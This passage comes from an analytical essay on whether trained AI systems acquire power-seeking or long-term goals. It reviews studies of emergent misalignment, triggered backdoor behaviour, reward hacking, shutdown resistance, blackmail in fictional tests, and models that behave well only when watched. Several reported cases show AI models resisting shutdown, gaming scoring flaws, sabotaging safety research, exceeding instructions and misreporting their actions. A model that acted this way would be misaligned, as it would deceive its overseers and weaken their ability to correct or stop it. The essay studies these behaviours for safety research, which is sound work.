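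If training drew evenly from all possible rankings of the objects, the agents would split equally on every choice. They did split about equally between red and green lines, probably because the training did little to favour one grid over the other. But in the original coloured mazes, most agents chose the gem over the red line. How much the learned goals vary between agents depends on whether the training and the network favour some goals over others.

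Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both found its way well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a company's model came from such an outlier run, every copy would share its odd preferences. The researchers point out that training the largest models hundreds of times to look for outliers would be infeasible.

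Similar differences appear outside games. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers trained copies of pretrained image models to judge whether two shapes were the same. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples. In each of the two setups that generalised best, most of the five copies did well on three unfamiliar kinds of image, but one or two did much worse on all three.

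Ordinary test scores may not reveal such differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared image networks that differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best scored above 95. But after long training, networks that did better than average on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half, which suggests that the seeds were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of data.

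### Insecure code and villains

Training on insecure code can make language models malicious. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

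Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't become broadly malicious. The models trained on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent suggested by the training examples matters more than the code itself. They got a similar effect by training on sequences of numbers, such as 666 and 911, that a model had written after being told to be evil.

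The harmful behaviour can also be hidden. In the original study, *Emergent Misalignment*, models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared were broadly misaligned only when that trigger was present.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the effect occurs because narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so there was no safety training to erode. The comparison is rough because this model answered everything with code, and it could be hard to tell whether an answer showed insecure code or general malice.

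Two studies of models' internal activity support the persona selection model's explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a character learned in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a component of a model's internal activity that, when strengthened, pushes the model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate this component most strongly contain quotes from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four other models. Adjusting single components raised the rate of misaligned answers in a normal model to as much as 62 per cent and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the source of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

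The model could instead have learned to misbehave only on the training task. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers trained models to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise, which required adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. This would fit the volume hypothesis if more stable solutions also take up more of the space of weights. It also fits the idea that networks tend to learn simple rules, since "give bad advice" is simpler than "give bad advice, but only about medicine".

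Fictional villains are more likely to talk about domination than a system with a randomly picked goal would be, so pretraining could favour power-seeking for reasons unrelated to counting possible goals. However, Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so a model that praises enslaving humans in one answer isn't necessarily working towards it.

### Always choosing A

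In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested language models in a setup similar to CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions in which A was always correct, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

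A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99 per cent of the time on new questions with the correct answer in a random position, and got 26 per cent right, compared with about 67 per cent for the same model trained with shuffled options. A Llama model with 8 billion weights also fell to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, even though they received the same rewards. Results for some models varied a lot between seeds.

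Some models worked out the right answer and then chose a different one. For example, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model, used as a judge, found that on 66 per cent of questions the Qwen model's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong. A stricter check, which required the correct number to appear in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent.

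The habit of choosing A carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-weight model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training with shuffled options. When asked whether to earn money by killing people or by honest work, it chose killing in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Mishra and colleagues then trained it for 200 more steps with shuffled options, but it still chose killing 70 per cent of the time when that was option A.

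The training design probably made the shortcut especially easy to learn. Models first answered with just a letter, then answered before reasoning, and only later reasoned before answering. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before its reasoning could increase its reward.

### Few proxies, but not always the intended goal

The networks in these experiments learned to run right, collect keys, follow a guide, choose option A or talk like a villain. A uniformly random draw from all the rules compatible with their training would almost never produce one this simple. Each rule depends on something that was prominent in the training data or already learned in pretraining.

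These results look tidy partly because researchers usually test for a proxy they already have in mind. Langosco and colleagues note that other goals might also explain what their agents did. The searches for outliers among hundreds of agents are better evidence, and they turned up some strange ones. Proxies that look obvious afterwards can also be hard to predict. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the first results on emergent misalignment came out failed to predict them.

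Thorstad argues that goals misgeneralize less often, and in fewer ways, as systems become more capable and train in a broader range of environments. A simple agent may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. The CoinRun and monster experiments support part of this argument, since slightly more varied training largely fixed the problem. The larger Qwen models' resistance to choosing A also supports part of it.

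The other cases suggest that being able to explain a mistake doesn't prevent it, since the models that calculated the right answer still chose A. Greater capability doesn't always help either. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1. That trend may depend on the training data, though, because Edward Turner (who did not work on the power-seeking theorems), Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with only half a billion weights by using different examples.

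Training environments also have to vary in the features that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. CoinRun's 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which was always at the end of the level, so adding more of them would not have distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. Shah and colleagues point out that some features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone choosing to fix them. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants for a user who now wants video calls.

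Thorstad also says that no known example comes close to the misgeneralization needed for an AI system to disempower humanity. That is true of all the cases here. But the systems in these experiments, such as the mouse in a maze, had no way to disempower anyone, so the experiments can't show what a system with that ability would do.

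## Whether bounded tasks teach bounded goals

Every task in those experiments had an end, and most of the tasks companies train AI systems on have one too. The office program has one day's invoices to sort and stops at six. If training on limited tasks produces equally limited goals, a trained system will have little use for power beyond what its current task requires.

A goal can be limited in time, scope or amount, and one limit doesn't imply the others. If a program's goal is to sort as many invoices as possible by six o'clock, invoices sorted after six don't count, but until then more is always better. If the goal is to sort fifty invoices, a fifty-first adds nothing, but there may be no deadline. A goal that concerns only one inbox is limited in scope, but might still give the program a reason to guard that inbox forever.

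### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith calls a goal within-episode if it doesn't concern anything that happens after the episode, and beyond-episode if it does. A within-episode goal need not mention episodes or time. For example, a model whose only goal is for its answer to be honest has a within-episode goal, because nothing that happens later changes how honest the answer was.

Training updates depend only on what happens within the episode, so a model gains no reward by caring about later results and can lose some. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Trainers can create such conflicts on purpose. If a model wants gold coins over all time, they could offer it more coins after the episode in exchange for giving some up now, then penalise it for accepting. But this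 works reliably only while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it may turn the offer down to protect its goal.

If no such conflict arises, wanting the problem solved at any time earns the same reward as wanting it solved within five minutes, so training does not favor the goal with the limit. Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack time limits by default. Ngo and colleagues add that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". In a count weighted by simplicity, if the time limit took 10 bits to specify, the unlimited goal would start out 1,024 times as likely as the limited one.

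However, simplicity doesn't always favour the unlimited goal. "Give an honest answer" has no deadline, but it concerns only the answer. Turning it into a goal about the future, such as maximising the number of honest answers in the world, would take extra bits. The unlimited goal is more likely to be simpler when the task is to bring about some state of the world, such as a solved problem or a full warehouse.

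Ngo and colleagues also point out that networks trained on short versions of a task can often do longer ones, and that people evolved to seek their neighbours' approval but now seek it from strangers around the world. The first observation is about ability, and a network that can add longer numbers than it saw in training doesn't necessarily have the goal of adding more of them. The human case is more relevant because it is about goals, but people differ a lot in how far they extend theirs.

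Even a system that learns a time limit may measure time differently from its developers. A personal assistant that always had 100 clicks to finish a task might learn to care about the next 100 clicks, which could take months if its user is slow to reply. Carlsmith thinks such mismatches make beyond-episode goals more likely.

### Routes to a beyond-episode goal

Carlsmith describes three ways a schemer's long-term goal could arise. In one, a model starts to want gold coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist, and realises only later that good behaviour in training would protect this goal. In another, the model already understands its training when the goal forms. For example, a model trained to do science might become curious about the universe in general, then decide that it can learn more by cooperating for now.

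On the third route, training extends the goal's time horizon because this raises the reward. Suppose a model's curiosity about the current episode distracts it from its work. If that curiosity extended over centuries, the model would have a reason to work hard now and explore later. The number of goals that favour scheming would then hardly matter, because training would be searching for one of them.

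But gradient descent makes small changes, and each has to improve the score. Making the curiosity last slightly longer would probably not give the model a reason to scheme. Carlsmith imagines a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny change to his brain would make him care about the distant future instead. He doesn't rule out gradient descent causing such a shift in a model, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can do in a network with so many weights.

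A system with a jumble of short-term drives might also reflect on them and conclude that it really wants something long-term, as some people do. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this comparison to humans, because many thoughtful people still choose short-term goals, and AI safety researchers who care about the far future may overestimate how natural such concern is.

### How short-sighted does an agent have to be?

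The formal results usually represent a limit on time by discounting. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem needs at least one state whose discounted visit count, V, is greater than 1. If the agent first reaches a state at step k and then stays there,

V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ).

Setting V equal to 1 gives the discount factor above which the theorem can use that state:

| Step at which the agent reaches the state | V exceeds 1 if γ is above | Weight of a value at that step, at this γ |
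|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent with a γ of 0.8 if every state it could keep returning to is at least ten steps away. Such an agent may still stay on, but the swap of values no longer proves that it will. The last column shows how short-sighted an agent has to be to fall outside the theorem. Even if an agent gives a value 1,000 steps away only about half a per cent of the weight of an immediate one, an endless stay there can be worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state.

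A deadline is a stricter limit. Suppose the agent counts every step up to step T equally and ignores everything afterwards. If it arrives at step k and stays, V is T − k + 1, which exceeds 1 only if k is less than T. So if the office program ignores everything after six, a computer it can't control until seven is worthless to it, however long it could keep the computer afterwards. But at nine in the morning, the program still has a reason to avoid being switched off. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and note that survival matters to an agent with that goal only until it has fetched the coffee.

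Limiting the scope of an agent's goal helps less than one might expect, because it doesn't limit what the agent might use to pursue that goal. A program whose goal concerns only one inbox could still find another company's computers useful for protecting that inbox.

### Having enough

Limiting how much an agent wants doesn't remove its reason to stay on either. Pac-Man needed only one piece of fruit, and survival was still best under most versions of his values. The earlier agent had to settle in one of ten states, one of which was shutdown. If it doesn't discount future value, it stays on nine times in ten, even when it collects its state's value only once.

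Now suppose we draw the ten values evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can shut down at step 1 but needs until step 10 to reach any of the other nine states. The chance that it avoids shutdown becomes 0.9 × γ⁹, which is 82 per cent if γ is 0.99, 35 per cent if γ is 0.9, and about 0.2 per cent if γ is 0.5. A limit on amount is therefore much more effective in an agent that is also impatient.

A satisficer accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best, like the Pac-Man agent that picked at random among endings worth at least 3. Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers also tend to seek power. In the example with ten states and no discounting, a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable states still avoids shutdown nine times in ten. If it instead picks the easiest acceptable state, and shutting down is the easiest, it shuts down at least 70 per cent of the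 time with a threshold of 0.3. A satisficing office program could behave either way, depending on whether the list is finished. Until then, shutting down isn't good enough. Afterwards, every option is good enough, so the program has no reason to prefer staying on.

This assumes that the program knows it has finished. Ngo and colleagues describe an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an agent almost certain it has achieved its goal will keep making larger plans to become more certain. If a finished list is worth 1 and another check would raise the program's confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the check is worth 0.0009. An agent that cares about nothing else will carry it out, then look for another. Yudkowsky concludes that increasingly rational agents won't have goals of limited scope. This seems too strong, because a fully rational agent can also care slightly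 about the resources it uses. It would stop if it valued the resources needed for another check at more than 0.0009. But training would have to teach it to care about those resources as well as about the list.

Current language models sometimes resist shutdown, apparently because they want to finish a task. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, putting the task first was the stated reason for 12 to 26 per cent of failures to stop, depending on the set of tasks. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but still delayed shutting down, because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. Models failed to stop least often when told that the team had cancelled the task. In sessions recorded from real developers, they failed to stop 0.3 per cent of the time in this case, compared with 2.7 per cent after a plain request to stop. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but these results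 are what we would expect if the models wanted to keep running only while the work was still worth doing.

Thorstad discusses a stronger case, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that such resistance disappeared in three models if the instructions explained how to shut down, or if the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a goal of survival should still have resisted being replaced, so the models in the original experiment probably avoided shutdown to finish the problems.

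### What short-sighted training produces

It isn't always obvious how far ahead training rewards a system for looking. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit developers call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training penalises the system for neglecting results. For example, we might call each predicted word an episode, but training also strengthens computations at one word that help the model predict later ones.

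Carlsmith reports a 2020 experiment by David Krueger and colleagues. Each day, an agent could either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the researchers treated each day as a separate episode. A simple policy gradient method learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future episodes. An agent that usually gave points away also usually received 10 points from the day before, so giving appeared to bring more reward than taking.

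Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shortened the period over which training rewards an agent. Their method trains each action only on its own reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero in training. To make the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer also rewards actions that look likely to help later, without waiting to see whether they do.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also strengthened the choice of tests, and the model learned to write correct but very easy ones. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of tests. The short-sighted method used the same rewards, but the reward for passing did not affect how the model was trained to write tests. This model had a lower measured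 score but wrote better code.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to describe otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality and then use the tone of its summary to decide, but the short-sighted method did not.

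These results support part of the case for inheritance. When training didn't reward a two-step plan, the models didn't learn one. But the models couldn't pursue anything after the episode, so the experiments don't show whether the models' goals extended beyond it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, since a model might get longer-term aims from a character it has learned to play.

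A model could also learn long-term aims from its overseer's approval. Carlsmith considers a company that rewards a model each day for actions that seem likely to increase the company's profits over many years. If the raters judge well, the model that earns the most reward may be one that actually wants long-term profit, even though each episode lasts only a day.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

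The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to be neutral about how long they run, instead of limiting how far ahead they care. Such an agent has preferences between courses of action that last equally long but none between courses of different lengths, so it chooses between lengths at random. The theorems about shutdown don't apply to it, because they all assume that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If training can produce such an agent, counting only goals that rank every pair of outcomes would leave it out.

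*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the idea on simple agents in a single small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and unfamiliar grids. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and reach a coin worth 4. An agent rewarded for the value of its coins would learn to press the button.

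Cullen and colleagues first divide the value of the coins by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so either coin earns 1. With two possible lengths, they then multiply the result by 0.9^(a − (i − 1)/2), where i is the number of the current run and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. If the agent pressed the button in each of the first ten runs, pressing it in the eleventh multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵ (about 0.59), while not pressing it multiplies the reward by 0.9⁻⁵ (about 1.69). The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to press the button half the time.

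On 200 unfamiliar grids, agents trained with two versions of the method scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing each of two lengths equally often. On a single grid, a score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time, so these agents were far from indifferent. Within the length they chose, they also collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the available coins than ordinary agents did. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96.

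The post *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training for neutrality reduced the average probability of paying from 62 to 30 per cent in a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 per cent in a Llama model. The effect of training therefore partly extended to a situation it hadn't covered, though both models would still pay fairly often.

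Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up the benefits of running longer. Such an agent would press the button only half the time, even if pressing it let the agent collect a thousand coins instead of one. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness wouldn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for equally long. They acknowledge that the total value of the coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but rewarding that would teach agents to prefer longer runs. The loss seems acceptable when people decide how long a system runs, but it would be more serious for an agent that should sometimes ask for more time.

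### Longer tasks

Developers are training models on increasingly long tasks, which makes bounded goals less reassuring even if models always inherit them from bounded tasks. An agent that cares only about the current episode has little use for power in a five-minute episode, but in a two-week episode it has a reason on the first day to avoid being shut down, and possibly to hide behaviour that would get it shut down. Carlsmith notes that such an agent can look a lot like a schemer.

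Long tasks also rule out very short-sighted agents. An agent will pass up an immediate reward of 0.1 for a reward of 1 a hundred steps later only if its discount factor γ satisfies γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.1, which requires a γ above about 0.977. This exceeds the 0.966 at which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem starts to apply to states a hundred steps away. If the agent learns a single discount factor for everything, training it to be patient enough for the task also gives it a reason to seek power that takes as long to acquire.

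Developers could avoid some of this by splitting a long task into short steps and having an overseer judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Longer episodes have one safety advantage, because they let developers observe and penalise more of a system's behaviour.

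Training can't directly reward a system for caring about the unlimited future, even on very long tasks. Carlsmith points out that if training lasts six months, no update can depend on what an action actually caused more than six months later. A system trained this way could still end up caring about the next thousand years, but only through its raters' predictions or the way its goal generalised.

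## What penalizing observed power-seeking selects for

When developers see a system seeking power in training, they can penalise it. Suppose the office program disables its six o'clock shutdown timer, the staff notice, and the company gives it a large negative reward. After enough penalties, the program shuts down at six every day. Several goals would produce this behaviour, and some of them would also lead the program to disable the timer again once nobody was there to penalise it.

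### Goals that survive the penalty

The program might assign negative value to power, and so avoid disabling the timer even when disabling it would help with the invoices. We can call such a program averse.

The program might instead have a goal for which power is useless. If its only goal is to finish today's list, and it always finishes by five, it gains nothing from running past six. This indifferent program never touches the timer, so the penalty never applies and can't change how it treats timers. The first time a list is too long to finish by six, the program may have a reason to keep running past six.

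Finally, the program might be cautious, meaning that its goal favours seeking power only when doing so goes unpunished. For example, a program that wants to sort as many invoices as possible over the coming years would leave the timer alone if it expected a penalty to change its goal or get it replaced. Schemers are cautious, but so is a program that cares only about today's reward, since a penalty would lower that reward.

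All of these programs earn the same reward while the staff are watching. As with the reward-seeker, the schemer and the patchwork, training on that reward therefore doesn't change their relative odds unless the cautious one makes a mistake. It also doesn't directly limit the values an agent places on states it has never visited, the values that Krakovna and Kramar rearrange in their shutdown theorem.

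### How much a clean record tells us

Suppose before any penalties, training has a 10 per cent chance of producing a program averse to disabling the timer, a 30 per cent chance of one indifferent to disabling it, and a 60 per cent chance of one whose goal favours disabling it. Half of the programs in the last group foresee the penalty and leave the timer alone, while the other half disable it and get caught.

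Now we learn that a program went through training without touching the timer. Out of 100 programs, 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 would do the same, and 30 of those 70 have a goal that favours disabling the timer. The probability that the program has such a goal has fallen from 60 to 43 per cent, while the probability that it is averse has risen only from 10 to 14 per cent.

More generally, if a fraction f of the programs whose goals favour disabling the timer predict the penalty and avoid it, the probability that a program that is never penalized has such a goal is 0.6f/(0.4 + 0.6f).

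| Share that foresee the penalty | Goal favours disabling the timer | Averse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 50% | 43% | 14% |
| 90% | 57% | 11% |
| All | 60% | 10% |

If every program foresees the penalty, a clean record provides no evidence. More capable systems are presumably better at predicting what their trainers will penalise, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence as systems improve.

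The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If training had a 60 per cent chance of producing an averse program and a 10 per cent chance of producing one that favours disabling the timer, and half of the latter programs foresaw the penalty, a clean record would leave a 5 per cent chance that the program favours disabling the timer. So months of good behaviour from the same program may not settle a disagreement between two people about which goals training tends to produce.

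Repeated opportunities to disable the timer help catch cautious programs if those programs make mistakes. Suppose a cautious program has a 1 per cent chance on each occasion, independent of the others, of wrongly concluding that nobody is watching. Its chance of getting through 100 occasions without being caught is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In the original example, this would reduce the 30 cautious programs to 11, and the probability that a program with a clean record favours disabling the timer to about 22 per cent. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a program that recognises one kind of test will probably recognise the next test of the same kind.

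This calculation assumes that the company discards the programs it catches, but gradient descent changes their weights and continues training them. In the original example, the company catches 30 programs out of 100. If the penalty makes all 30 averse, the final population has 40 averse programs, 30 indifferent ones and 30 cautious ones. If it makes all 30 cautious, 60 of the 100 programs still have a goal that favours disabling the timer, as many as before. Optimists and pessimists about penalties disagree mostly about which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

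### What a penalised system learns

The optimistic view is that penalties teach networks a general aversion to seeking power. "Leave the timer alone" is a simpler rule than "leave the timer alone when someone would notice". The preference for simple rules, which may give networks goals without time limits, could therefore also make them avoid seeking power when nobody is watching.

However, a cautious program doesn't have to store the exception as a separate rule. If it already predicts the consequences of its actions to sort invoices well, it can work out that disabling the timer is a bad idea today because the staff are watching.

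Ngo and colleagues make the pessimistic case that power-seeking often produces results developers reward, so penalising the cases they notice may reward the cases they miss. Suppose taking another department's files helps the program earn one extra point, and the penalty for getting caught is five points. On average, the program loses 3.5 points by taking the files if the staff notice 90 per cent of the time, but gains half a point if they notice 10 per cent of the time. In the second case, training favours taking the files discreetly over leaving them alone. A penalty of more than ten points would reverse this, but no penalty is large enough if the staff never notice.

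Learning to seek power only when unobserved doesn't require foresight, because the updates strengthen whatever earned reward. Ngo and colleagues mention simple digital organisms that evolved to suppress an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. These organisms weren't neural networks, but they show that selection can produce conditional behaviour without planning.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a penalty that covered only one form of harmful request. The model lost reward for answering a request as originally written but gained reward for answering the same request rewritten as a maths problem. After 60 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of new maths-style requests, up from 8 per cent. The rate for plain requests barely changed.

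So the penalty did not produce a general aversion to helping with harmful requests. The reward did not produce a general willingness to help either, since the model still refused most requests rewritten as scenes from a story. But the experiment made the exception easy to learn, because half of each training batch had the maths wording and the reward for answering was deliberate. Developers' real blind spots are probably rarer and harder for a model to recognise, which would make the optimistic view more plausible in real training than in this experiment.

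### Misalignment learned from reward hacking

Developers can also try to penalise bad behaviour after a model has learned it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with such flaws, and the models learned to exploit them. In another case of emergent misalignment, the models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded them for this.

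The Anthropic researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback about chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the models carried out tasks. The models may have learned to behave well wherever they expected a penalty, but it is at least as likely that the training taught them how to behave in conversations and had little effect on anything else. Either way, good behaviour in chat was poor evidence of how they would behave when carrying out a task.

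Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, worked better. It reduced the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The models still hacked, but, as with insecure code written on request, the behaviour no longer suggested a bad character. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the method interrupts a link between reward hacking and misalignment in general that the models learned in pretraining.

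In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, while those trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But a group at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

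Inoculation can also leave a model misaligned in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that made wrong answers acceptable. When they repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the effect. Anthropic's models generated their own answers and reasoned in writing, which may explain part of their better results.

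How much misalignment remains after corrective training also varies. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard test questions. When they asked it to format its answers as code, the rate rose to 25 per cent. When they instead trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the code format was only 0.41 per cent, though this was still about ten times the rate without the format.

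These models had learned to behave differently around code, and the standard questions contained no code, so the models probably weren't hiding anything. A developer who treats every failure outside the tests as evidence of a cautious goal would overestimate how often training produces one. However, a model that misbehaves only around code can still do a lot of damage if its job is to write code.

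### Training against scheming and testing for it

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained models not to scheme. Khursheed and colleagues report that the effects weakened only slightly when the models underwent further reinforcement learning to improve their abilities, which suggests that the models had learned something fairly durable.

A model that schemes less in tests after such training may have become averse to scheming or better at recognising tests, and either change would produce the same scores. To tell which happened, researchers need tests that the model mistakes for real use, or a way to change whether it believes it is being tested.

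Training a model on situations close to a test also makes the test's results less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, as earlier models had done in fictional scenarios. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic did not train on them. The training nearly eliminated the behaviour that the tests measured but did less to reduce the underlying problem.

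Tests do catch some problems before release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and fail to describe its actions accurately. Extensive training had not removed these behaviours or taught the model to hide them well enough to pass. The behaviours aren't necessarily power-seeking, since a model can exceed its instructions just to finish a task.

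How a developer responds to a failed test affects how informative later tests will be. If the developer trains the model on the failed tests until it passes, the tests become another penalty that a cautious model would survive. If the developer instead uses the failure to find and fix a fault in the training, a later pass is better evidence. Even then, each new attempt is another chance for a model that merely does well on tests to pass.

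### Teaching reasons and character

Some researchers have tried to shape the goal behind a model's behaviour instead of penalising particular acts. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system had a chance to do something unethical for the sake of its goal and didn't take it. This only reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour in similar tests from 22 to 15 per cent.

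When the examples also included the AI system's explanation of its ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of examples. The final actions were acceptable both with and without the explanations, so the reasons appear to have made most of the difference. Examples that show only good actions fit an averse, an indifferent or a cautious system equally well. An explanation of why blackmail would be wrong fits an averse system best, although a cautious one could learn to write it too.

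Quite different training also improved the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model faced no dilemma itself and took no action, yet this training improved the test results as much as the larger set of explained examples did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In one step, a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. A model that had only learned to recognise tests would have been unlikely to improve after giving advice about other people's problems.

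Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This fits the persona selection model, since the stories change the kind of AI character the network predicts. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the trained models still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had apparently learned a description of Claude without fully adopting it.

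*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) similarly recommends describing who the model is instead of giving it rules for particular situations. A statement such as "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the whole character, while a rule covers only the cases it mentions. The paper also warns that teaching one trait could affect others. If training a model to avoid risk also made it seek more power, the overall result could be worse.

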